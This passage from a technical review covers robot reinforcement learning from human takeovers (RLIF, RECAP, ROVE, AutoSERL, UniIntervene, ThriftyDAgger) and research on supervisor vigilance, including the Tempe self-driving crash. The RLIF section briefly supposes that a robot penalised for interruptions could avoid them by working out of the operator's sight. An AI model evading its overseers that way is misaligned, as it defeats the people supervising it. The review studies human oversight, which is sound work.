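HIL-SERL learns from what the operator does during a takeover, while the earlier *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) learns from the fact that a takeover happened. *RLIF* gives the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, so nobody has to define success. The paper uses the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, but the penalty teaches it to avoid getting that close to a collision.

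The penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. If an action makes a takeover certain ten steps later, its value is $-0.99^{10}$, or about −0.90, ignoring any later takeovers. PAINT's penalty applies only to irreversible states, while this one also applies when a robot is merely stalling, if the operator loses patience and takes over.

RLIF depends more on when people step in than on how well they control the robot. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts. One expert scored about 10 out of 100 at turning a pen in a robotic hand, but it could usually tell when its own action was better than the agent's. An agent trained on the expert's takeovers scored 64, compared with 28 when the takeovers came at random moments and 29 for HG-DAgger, a method that imitates the corrections.

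Their theorem gives a reason for the difference. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ the value of the person's own steering, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ the value of the policy by which the person judges the robot. If the agent avoids takeovers as well as possible, it falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\min\left\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\right\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

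Here $\delta$ is the loss in value that the person tolerates before stepping in, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the agent's actions differ from those of the other two policies. The bound for imitation contains only the term with $V^{\text{exp}}$. A person who is good at judging when to step in can therefore still train a good robot with RLIF, even if they steer it badly.

On a physical arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After 20 minutes, including resets and stops, it inserted the peg every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success.

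The method saves the work of writing a reward function but relies on the operator to notice mistakes. A mistake the operator misses earns 0, the same as good work, so the agent does not learn to avoid it. The agent also learns to avoid interruptions, which is what Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent. This is harmless as long as the agent can avoid them only by doing the task well, but a robot that could work out of the operator's sight could avoid them that way instead.

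### Learning from takeovers at company scale

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains a large vision-language-action model on its own successes and failures. The method, RECAP, starts with a model already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempts a task many times. An expert monitors some attempts and can take over, while others run without corrections. Each attempt is labeled a success or a failure.

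A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 200 remaining steps, and after 50 more steps it predicts 120. The robot has saved 30 steps, so those actions have an *advantage* of +30. During training, the program adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and adds "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns from all the data, good and bad, and when the robot is working, the model's input includes "Advantage: positive".

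Corrections always get the positive label, whatever the network predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but note that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that even experts vary in quality. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find behaviour it would not discover alone. Subtler improvements, such as speed, have to come from the robot's own practice.

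RECAP more than doubled successful attempts per hour on two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs are evidence of how long a trained robot can work, but they do not measure the hours experts spent monitoring and labelling beforehand.

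### When the takeover itself is clumsy

The assumption that people correct robots well is weakest for humanoids. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers at XPENG Robotics and several universities trained a humanoid with dexterous hands to erase a whiteboard and to put bread into a toaster. Taking over from the policy requires two people. A supervisor notices the problem and pauses the policy, while an operator in a motion-capture suit looks through a headset and tries to match the robot's posture. The supervisor then hands over control.

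Even skilled operators begin a takeover badly. They hesitate, pull the hand back, or carry on from a position already close to failure. *ROVE* calls this the *adaptation stage*, and the robot should not learn from it as if it were expert work. HG-DAgger, which imitates the whole takeover, performed worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and its robot often moved hesitantly.

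ROVE builds on RECAP's advantage labels and changes two things. A large penalty marks the end of the adaptation stage, whereas RLIF places its penalty at the start of the takeover. The value estimate is also deliberately optimistic. It gives weight $\tau$ to outcomes better than the current estimate and $1-\tau$ to worse ones. Suppose that half the recordings from some state end with a return of −100 and the other half, after clumsy takeovers, with −500. The average is −300, but with $\tau = 0.9$ the estimate settles at −140, because

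$$0.9\,(-100+140) + 0.1\,(-500+140) = 0.$$

The estimate thus reflects what a good recovery from that state can achieve.

Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 trials on the whiteboard task and from 17 to 26 out of 30 on the toaster task. The evidence for where to put the penalty is weaker. With the penalty at the start of the takeover, successes fell from 16 to 10 out of 20, but that version also estimated value over a longer horizon, which on its own reduced successes to 13. The position of the penalty therefore accounts for at most three of the six lost successes.

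Clumsy takeovers also leave the robot idle. The humanoid stands still while the operator copies its posture. The researchers cut these pauses from the recordings, so a count of robot steps would not include them.

### One demonstration in place of the operator

Liu and colleagues wrote rules to handle the situations, described earlier, in which HIL-SERL's operators had to step in. Their system, AutoSERL, needs one recorded demonstration. At each step it compares the gripper's position with a short window that moves forward through the recording over time. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the system steers it to within 5 millimetres of that point. It skips the correction if the point lies behind the robot, since moving back would undo progress.

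A second rule deals with jamming. If the gripper is close to the target object and has advanced less than 5 millimetres along the recorded demonstration in 20 steps, the system moves it back to a safe position and replays the next part. The third rule ends all this help once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections.

The trained policies succeeded in all 50 trials on each of six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and hanging up a spoon.

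| Task | AutoSERL (minutes of training) | HIL-SERL (minutes of training) |
|---|---|---|
| USB connector | 8 | 6 |
| Plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Drawer | 45 | 45 |

The starting positions never varied in these comparisons, which favours a method that follows a fixed path. But the robot did more than copy the demonstration, since its first policy with perfect results in the plug task took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

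The rules depend on each other. Without the rule for jamming, the robot learned more slowly than with no help, because the guidance sometimes led it into positions where it got stuck. Without the third rule, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined, because the robot came to rely on the corrections.

AutoSERL removed the takeovers, but a person still judged whether each attempt had succeeded, because that judgement supplied the reward.

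### Steering back when the value stops rising

A single recording covers few kinds of failure. UniIntervene, the method of Deng and colleagues, learns from many recorded attempts when to help and where to steer. It first estimates the value $V_t$ of the current situation, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at success. A low value is not a reason to step in, since every attempt passes through low values. The method instead looks for a lack of progress over the last eight steps:

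$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\left(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\right),$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in value at each step. The expected gain of 0.005 per step would take the robot from start to finish in 200 steps. With the published threshold, recovery begins when $R_t$ reaches zero, in other words when the weighted average gain drops to 0.005 or less.

Suppose the value rises by 0.02 at each of seven steps and then drops by 0.05 as the gripper touches the socket. The last step contributes 0.055 to the sum and the earlier ones −0.070, so the total is negative and the policy keeps control. If the value stays flat for eight steps, every term is positive and the system takes over.

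It then searches a memory of past episodes for the most similar difficult moment and retrieves a high-value state that the robot reached later in that episode. A separate policy steers the robot towards this state for eight steps at a time. The memory is small, with 120 entries for most tasks and 240 for folding a towel.

The fall in human control reported in the first section was 57 per cent relative to HIL-SERL. Success across the same five tasks rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but with 20 trials per task that difference could easily be due to chance. Deng and colleagues note that the trigger is only as reliable as the value estimate, and that recovery is less reliable for failures not stored in the memory.

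### Choosing among three controllers

UniIntervene learns when to help before training starts and doesn't change afterwards, while the robot keeps improving. Help that was useful in the first ten minutes may get in the way an hour later. In a follow-up, UniIntervene++, Deng and colleagues let a second learning agent, the *scheduler*, decide during training who controls the arm. It has three choices:

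- The robot's own policy continues for a limited number of steps.
- A *trajectory correction* steers the arm to a reachable point on a recorded demonstration.
- A scripted program, the *CodePolicy*, uses estimated object positions to carry out a sequence of movements and gripper actions.

The scheduler takes as input the camera image and a summary of its recent choices, including how far the arm moved and what forces it met. It estimates a Q-value for each choice and picks the available choice with the highest one. The trajectory correction is unavailable if no point on the demonstration is within reach, and the CodePolicy is unavailable if it cannot find a workable plan.

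For a choice that lasts $k$ steps, the scheduler's reward is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j} \;-\; c \;-\; c_{\text{dur}}\min\left(\frac{k}{K},\,1\right).$$

The first term is the task reward earned in those steps. The call cost $c$ is zero for the robot's own policy and positive for the two kinds of help, each with its own cost. The last term penalizes time, up to a maximum reached after $K$ steps. The scheduler adds the value of its best next choice, discounted by $\gamma^k$, so that it can compare choices of different lengths fairly.

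In an example with invented numbers, each choice lasts 20 steps, the penalty for calling for help is 0.05, the time penalty is 0.01, and the discount factor is 0.99. Early in training, the robot's own policy leaves the arm in a state with a value of 0.50, and the trajectory correction leaves it in one with a value of 0.60.

| Stage | Choice | Value afterwards | Discounted | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
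| Early | Own policy | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Early | Trajectory correction | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Later | Own policy | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Later | Trajectory correction | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The scheduler chooses the correction at first and later returns control to the policy, even though the correction would still leave the arm in a slightly better state. The call cost determines how early this happens.

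The scheduler cannot choose a human takeover, and its reward does not penalize one. The operator controlled the robot less in the experiments because the automated help left less to correct.

### Testing the policy without help

If the CodePolicy works well from the start, the scheduler can also keep choosing it, so the robot's own policy gets no practice and any improvement in it goes undetected. Deng and colleagues therefore reserve regular periods, called *probes*, in which only the robot's own policy may act.

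A probe measures how far the arm advances along the demonstrated path, not counting movement in irrelevant directions. Suppose the demonstration covers 10 centimetres in the time available and the required share is 0.7. The policy passes if it advances at least 7 centimetres without straying too far from the path, or if it completes the task. A takeover, a safety stop or a large deviation can end a probe early. Later probes get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after deviations or safety failures.

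Passing a probe gives the scheduler no extra reward, but it adds recent experience of the policy working alone to the scheduler's replay buffer. Probes suit tasks in which a failure does no lasting harm, as does letting flagged runs continue in order to find false alarms.

### Five tasks on one arm

Deng and colleagues compared four methods on a single UR7e arm. The tasks were moving a ring, inserting a tube, plugging in a USB connector, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

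| Method | Who helps during training | Success | Share of steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Operator | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | Rules from one demonstration, operator as fallback | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | Recovery policy learned beforehand, operator as fallback | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | Scheduler with two kinds of automated help, operator as fallback | 89.67% | 0.77% |

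Each success rate is an average over 60 trials per task, or 300 per method. UniIntervene++ had 18 more successes than HIL-SERL, which is moderately good evidence that its policy is better. Repeating trials does not measure how much the result would vary if somebody trained the robots again. The fall in human control is far too large to be measurement error.

Averaged over the whole of training, the robot received help in 56 per cent of its steps with UniIntervene++, about as much as HIL-SERL's operator gave. Software provided nearly all of the help in UniIntervene++. In the ring task, the policy's share of control rose gradually from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate when working alone rose from zero to 88 per cent.

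The scripted code contributed much of the success. Deng and colleagues removed the CodePolicy in two tasks, and success fell to zero in both because the robot hardly ever earned a reward without a person's help. Without the trajectory correction, success fell to about 50 per cent. Replacing the scheduler with random choices at fixed probabilities lowered success by 13 percentage points in the ring task and 5 in the towel task. All these versions kept the probes, so the experiments don't measure how much the probes contribute.

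Somebody had to write the CodePolicy's building blocks and set up the software that locates the objects. That work replaces some of the operator's, but the share of human control doesn't include it. UniIntervene++ can turn a rough script into a better policy if an engineer can script the task well enough to produce successes, but it is less useful for a task that nobody knows how to script.

AutoSERL did much worse here than in its own paper. In the ring task, the gripper sometimes closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL then returned the arm to the demonstrated path and finished the movement with an empty gripper. UniIntervene++ instead opened the gripper, realigned it and tried again.

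### Twenty-four seconds of steering

UniIntervene++ trained on the ring task for 131 minutes. The operator had control for 0.30 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds. With HIL-SERL, the operator had control for 39 per cent of the steps on the same task, which would be 51 minutes of a 131-minute run.

In all these runs, a person remained present to override the robot for safety. If that person stayed for the whole session, the terms of the cost formula change as follows.

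| Minutes of the operator's time | At HIL-SERL's share | With UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 51 | 0.4 |
| Watching, including deciding | 80 | 130.6 |
| Total | 131 | 131 |

Software took over the steering, and the operator spent that time watching instead. The paper doesn't report how long the operator watched or test what happens when the operator leaves. Reducing the steering is still useful if watching is less tiring, or if one person can then supervise several robots, but each of those needs its own evidence.

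Deng and colleagues report that takeovers with UniIntervene++ occurred mainly early in training, when the policy was still making unsafe movements. An operator might therefore save time by staying for the first half hour, then leaving but remaining reachable by phone. An experiment would first have to show that late takeovers are rare and that missing them does no harm.

### What a share of steps can hide

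The share of human control also depends on the operator. Deng and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on the same model of arm for both of their papers. In the whiteboard task, the operator had control for 30.5 per cent of the steps in the first paper and 63.1 per cent in the second. For the towel, the figures were 49.8 and 76.6 per cent. An automated method looks better when it is compared with an operator who steps in readily. UniIntervene's share in the whiteboard task was 10.9 per cent in both papers, which was 64 per cent lower than HIL-SERL's in the first paper and 83 per cent lower in the second.

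The intervention rate also depends on how researchers average it. Suppose the operator steers for 50 of the 100 steps in one episode and for none of the 300 steps in the next. HIL-SERL's measure averages the two episodes' rates, which gives 25 per cent. UniIntervene's measure divides all human steps by all steps, which gives 12.5 per cent.

Neither measure counts takeovers. One takeover of 200 steps and forty takeovers of five steps produce the same share, but with forty takeovers the operator has to make forty decisions and can hardly look away in between.

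### Accidents the robot cannot undo

Most of these experiments avoid irreversible states by design. In HIL-SERL's memory card task, the card counts as inserted before it locks into place, so the robot can pull it out again for the next attempt. In several tasks, the robot starts with the part already in its gripper, and a controller limits how hard it can push. The operator handles the remaining risks by taking over before damage happens. The finished computer started up, which suggests that training had not harmed its components.

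RLIF does not treat accidents separately. The agent receives a penalty of 1 whether a person takes over just before a mug falls or because the arm is slow. In RECAP, a failed attempt ends with a large penalty, and in the espresso task, dropping the filter holder or spilling coffee counts as failure. The penalty teaches the robot to avoid spills, but a person still has to clean up any that happen.

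The automated helpers mainly move the arm back. AutoSERL returns it to a safe position, assuming it still holds the object. UniIntervene would probably react to a mug falling off the table, because the value would stop rising, but it would then steer towards a remembered state with the mug still on the table. The CodePolicy can pick up an object that it can see and reach. For anything else, the person has to step in.

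These results are therefore much stronger evidence about stalling than about accidents. Neither AutoSERL nor the two UniIntervene studies report how often objects fell, what broke, or how many times a person reset the scene by hand. A manual reset between attempts, such as putting the mug back on the table, uses no robot steps, so the share of human control could be zero even if an operator reset the scene many times.

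## Experiments on the people who supervise

An operator who hardly ever has to steer, as with UniIntervene++, spends nearly the whole session watching. The cost formula counts every minute of watching the same, however well the person does it. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people keep watch, and in many experiments performance drops within half an hour.

### Mackworth's clock

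During the Second World War, British aircrews searched their radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The crews missed more submarines as a watch went on, despite thorough training and an obvious motive to do well. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research for crews of armoured vehicles, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

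In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then more slowly. A break restored it completely. A telephone message after an hour restored it at least partly, although waiting for the call had made people worse overall. Telling people in advance when to expect more skips had no effect.

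Researchers call this drop the *vigilance decrement*. In many later experiments, at least half of it occurred in the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reproduces three early results. In one, detection fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 to just above 50 per cent, over 80 minutes in one and 120 minutes in the other.

Mackworth's participants had a skip to detect every 100 seconds on average, whereas PAINT's simulated peg robot needed a reset only about every 40 minutes. In laboratory studies, people detect rarer signals less accurately and more slowly, so a supervisor probably becomes less reliable as the robot improves. People who first practise with frequent signals do better later, even when signals become rare. An operator who has watched a robot since it failed often may therefore supervise it better than a colleague who takes over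 once it rarely fails.

People are also more likely to notice a signal the longer it lasts, up to about four seconds. A mug slipping from the gripper may be visible for less than a second, but a mug on the floor stays there until somebody notices it. A lapse of attention is therefore more likely to keep a supervisor from preventing an accident than from discovering it afterwards.

Results from a clock may not carry over to every real job. A report by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, cites an early critic who noted that realistic simulations of radar and sonar searches usually showed no such decline over two hours. Experiments with more complicated displays gave conflicting results. When observers had three displays to watch, one group's performance declined from the first signal. With 6 to 36 sources of signals, other groups' performance declined little or not at all over several hours,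 though it was far from perfect throughout. A working robot gives its supervisor more to watch than a clock pointer does, so the clock results are better evidence that vigilance can fail than of how quickly it fails in someone supervising a robot.

### Why people miss more signals

A person may miss a robot's mistake because it looks too much like normal work, because they are reluctant to raise an alarm, or because they are thinking about something else. Signal detection theory separates the first two explanations by counting false alarms as well as misses. If $H$ is the share of signals a person reports and $F$ the share of harmless events they report by mistake, their *sensitivity* is

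$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Their *criterion* is how much evidence they require before reporting something.

Suppose a supervisor checks short clips of a robot at work. At first they flag 80 per cent of the clips with a mistake and 5 per cent of those without one. An hour later they flag only 65 per cent of the clips with a mistake. These invented figures fit all three explanations.

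| Supervisor | Mistakes flagged | False alarms | Measured $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| Later, requires more evidence | 65% | 1.8% | 2.49 |
| Later, distinguishes mistakes less well | 65% | 5% | 2.03 |
| Later, ignores 19% of the clips | 65% | 4.1% | 2.13 |

In the last case, the supervisor skips some clips but judges the rest as well as before, yet the calculated sensitivity is lower and the calculated criterion is stricter. With 200 harmless clips, we would expect ten false alarms from a supervisor who has lost sensitivity and eight from one who skips some clips, so the two would be hard to distinguish in one session.

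*The vigilance decrement* dates the dispute over causes to 1963. Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, although detections in their experiment did not fall. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. Some early researchers thought the cause depended on the pace of events, with sensitivity falling more when events came quickly. The 2025 review calls this view open to challenge, partly because false alarms are so rare in many of the studies.

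A related dispute is whether people get worse at watching because it is too hard or because it is too easy. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* sets out the first view, that watching uses up limited mental resources. This is supported by the finding that performance declines more when the task is more demanding. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes the second view, that the task demands so little that people respond automatically and their attention drifts. The two views suggest opposite remedies, since a second task would make an overloaded supervisor worse but might keep a bored one alert. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still list the cause of the decline as an unsolved problem, though managers can schedule breaks before it is known.

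### The test car in Tempe

People who watch a machine may also come to trust it too much and monitor it poorly, which is called *automation complacency*. People are worse at detecting failures when the machine seldom fails.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the employee.

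| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, but the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would look |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back its braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
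| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The operator spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times. Her longest glance there, earlier in the trip on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds. Records from the streaming service show that a television programme was playing throughout the journey. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the company's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

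The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that the company had removed or left out several other safeguards:

- Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. The company then gave both jobs to one person, after a tablet had made it easier to log events.
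- The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever the test system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the rest.
- The test system did not expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it would not brake hard merely to soften a collision it could no longer avoid.
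- Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's.

Watching a programme is a choice, so the crash is not a pure example of attention fading while an operator honestly tries to monitor the car. But the NTSB considers such prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* similarly describes drivers of automated cars who stop monitoring and turn to other tasks as their vigilance declines. One crash cannot show how often this happens, but even the company's infrequent checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

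After the crash, the company put a second person back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The braking is the most relevant change for robots because, like force limits on a robot arm, it works even when nobody is watching.

### How long it takes to regain control

The alert in Tempe sounded a fifth of a second before impact. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers respond to a request or a sudden hazard. The studies involved 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators, and yielded 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

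The next table gives average differences between conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it | 1.41 seconds faster |
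| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

The last two figures each come from five or fewer studies. The longest average time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so a slow takeover may mean only that the driver saw no need to hurry.

Allowing drivers only the average of 2.72 seconds would be unsafe. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can take much longer than the average, and that collisions come from these outliers. The analysis measured when drivers took over but not how well they then drove. One earlier review summarised by Zhang and colleagues judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate. More time generally led to better takeovers.

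These drivers were already at the controls with the road in front of them. Someone called to a robot from another room must also walk over and work out what the robot was doing and what went wrong. The operators of the XPENG humanoid described earlier hesitated and made clumsy first movements, even though the robot had paused while they got ready. A robot that needs help within three seconds therefore can't rely on a person who is doing something else.

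### Who decides when to switch

The next three methods all build on DAgger, a training method in which the robot acts and an expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. They differ in how they divide the work of supervision. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) identified two problems with DAgger. An expert who is not fully in control cannot keep a real vehicle safe, and also gives worse labels because the controls seem to respond late.

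With HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), the person takes full control whenever they think it necessary and hands it back when they are satisfied. The robot learns from what the person did while in control. In simulated and real driving, this produced better policies than DAgger or simple imitation, but the person has to watch all the time.

An earlier method, SafeDAgger, lets the robot request help. A classifier predicts whether the robot's next action would differ too much from the person's, and control changes hands whenever the prediction crosses a threshold. Near the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LazyDAgger* that each takeover interrupts the person's other work and adds a delay to the time spent helping.

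LazyDAgger therefore uses two thresholds. The robot calls for help when the predicted difference between its proposed action and the person's exceeds the higher one. The person then keeps control until the actual difference falls below the lower one, which in one experiment was a quarter of the higher. Compared with SafeDAgger, this reduced switches of control by an average of 60 per cent in three simulated tasks, and by 60 per cent when a physical robot handled fabric.

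A difference between the robot's action and the person's is still an imperfect sign of danger. The robot and the person can choose quite different paths for the gripper through open space without harm, but a difference of a few millimetres can matter when the gripper closes on a ring.

### ThriftyDAgger's gate

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, base the decision on whether the state is unfamiliar and whether the robot is likely to succeed. In their main task, a simulated arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. The gate works as follows:

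1. Five networks learn from different random samples of the person's actions. In each state, the program measures how much their proposed actions vary. A large variance means that the state is *novel*.
2. Another network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task. The *risk* is $1 - Q(s,a)$. A ring wedged against the cylinder may be familiar but risky.
3. The robot calls if novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.
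4. The person steers until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the risk is below its median over past states. This is much stricter than the condition for calling, so the robot does not ask again a moment later.
5. After each episode, the robot learns from the person's actions, and the program recalculates the thresholds.

The user sets a budget, which is the share of steps at which the robot may call for help. With a budget of 1 per cent and 5,000 past states, each threshold is the level that 50 of those states exceed. The novelty and risk gates each use the whole budget. In the ring task, the switching rate was 1.15 per cent for novelty and 0.79 per cent for risk, or nearly 2 per cent together.

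This spares the user from choosing thresholds by hand, but the robot then judges danger only relative to other states. It calls for help in roughly the worst 1 per cent of states, whether nearly all states are safe or a tenth are dangerous. With the threshold $c/L$ from the earlier section, it would call less often in the first case and more often in the second. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the budget at night, when fewer operators are available.

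### What the budget leaves out

Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of switches to human control, $L$ the delay that each switch causes and $I$ the number of steps the person then steers. Here $L$ is a time in steps, not a loss. The next table gives totals from training on the ring task, which lasted 10,000 steps for each method. The person's steps exclude the demonstrations recorded beforehand.

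| Method | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Average steps per takeover | Later success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 5 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 12 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 14 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 49 | 73% |

With a budget of 1 per cent, the person steered for 42 per cent of the run, because the budget limits the number of calls but not their length. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger burdened the person less than HG-DAgger only if each switch counted as more than about 61 steps. LazyDAgger had the lowest burden of the four however many steps a switch counted as, but it trained a weaker policy.

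The formula also leaves out the time spent watching the robot, and HG-DAgger's supervisor had to watch for all 10,000 steps. If that time is included, ThriftyDAgger takes less of the supervisor's time unless each switch takes longer than about 70 steps.

ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate may partly reflect the additional human steps it learned from. Those steps do not fully explain it, because a version without the novelty gate used 2,555 human steps, more than HG-DAgger did, and succeeded only 49 per cent of the time. In a smaller test, a physical surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 after training with HG-DAgger, a difference too small to show that either method is better.

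### Ten people and three robots

To measure the effect on supervisors, Hoque and colleagues recruited ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics. Each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task, using all four methods in random order. When a robot requested help, a chime sounded and the participant switched screens to steer it. If several robots requested help, they waited in a queue. Between requests, the participant played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs.

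With HG-DAgger there was no game. Participants watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in.

| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Tasks completed by the robots | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs found in the game | No game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Robot idle time (steps) | Not measured | 38 | 37 | 26 |
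| Time spent steering (seconds) | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of session (seconds) | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

Robots using ThriftyDAgger completed 80 per cent more tasks than those using LazyDAgger, and participants found 58 per cent more pairs. ThriftyDAgger required a participant's attention for 365 seconds, compared with 793 for HG-DAgger. Part of that difference arose because displaying three robots at once slowed the simulation.

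Afterwards, participants rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5 with questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Both ratings were lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for the other two methods. Participants found it tiresome to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger. With SafeDAgger, they felt the robots kept requesting help in very similar states, and they made little progress in the game.

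The results support having robots call for help only when the calls are well chosen. LazyDAgger's robots completed no more tasks than robots whose supervisors watched them, and SafeDAgger's completed fewer. A robot that calls too often can get less done, and try its supervisor's patience more, than one that never calls.

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply. With ThriftyDAgger, participants steered for 58 per cent of the session and calls came about every 80 seconds, so they never had long enough to become absorbed in other work. The sessions lasted 10 to 13 minutes, which is short for a decline in vigilance to appear, so the study may understate the disadvantage of constant watching. The simulated robot waits for each key press when under human control, so a slow response could not cause an accident.

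The 2026 study of people supervising a four-legged robot, described earlier, also supports this, but its sessions were just as short. Neither experiment left a supervisor alone with a robot that fails only once an hour. The two Atari overseers did watch for 4.5 hours and made some labelling errors.

### Watching or waiting for a call

When failures are rare, having the robot call for help has an advantage over having a person watch it. People get bored watching, and a chime is easier to notice than a gripper that has begun to slip. But the person who answers the call hasn't seen what led up to the problem. Whether that matters more than the risk of a watcher missing the failure depends on how quickly the situation gets worse.

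If a mug will fall in three seconds, a person called from elsewhere will arrive too late, as with the failure alarms described earlier. A person who is already watching can probably stop the arm in time. But if they look away a third of the time, as the operator in Tempe did, they may miss about one such moment in three.

If the robot can pause safely, its call for help can include a recording of the last half-minute and the reason for the alarm, so that the person understands the problem before acting. Otherwise, either an automatic safeguard has to act or somebody has to watch closely for short periods, with breaks.

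Better robots also make it harder to answer calls well, because supervisors get less practice. Drivers in the experiments took control a full second faster the second time, and people who had practised with frequent signals detected rare ones better. Someone whom a robot calls twice a month gets almost no practice compared with someone it calls every 80 seconds. Occasional practice calls, each taking a few minutes, might keep that person's skills up.

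## Machines in service and the people behind them

A person who answers calls instead of watching can look after several robots. How many depends on the *neglect time*, which is how long a robot works acceptably on its own, and the *interaction time*, which is how long one intervention takes. Suppose a robot works alone for 19 minutes on average and then needs one minute of help. It occupies a person for one minute in every 20, so one person can serve at most 20 such robots. If $T_n$ is the neglect time and $T_i$ the interaction time, the limit is

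$$F = \frac{T_n + T_i}{T_i} = \frac{T_n}{T_i} + 1.$$

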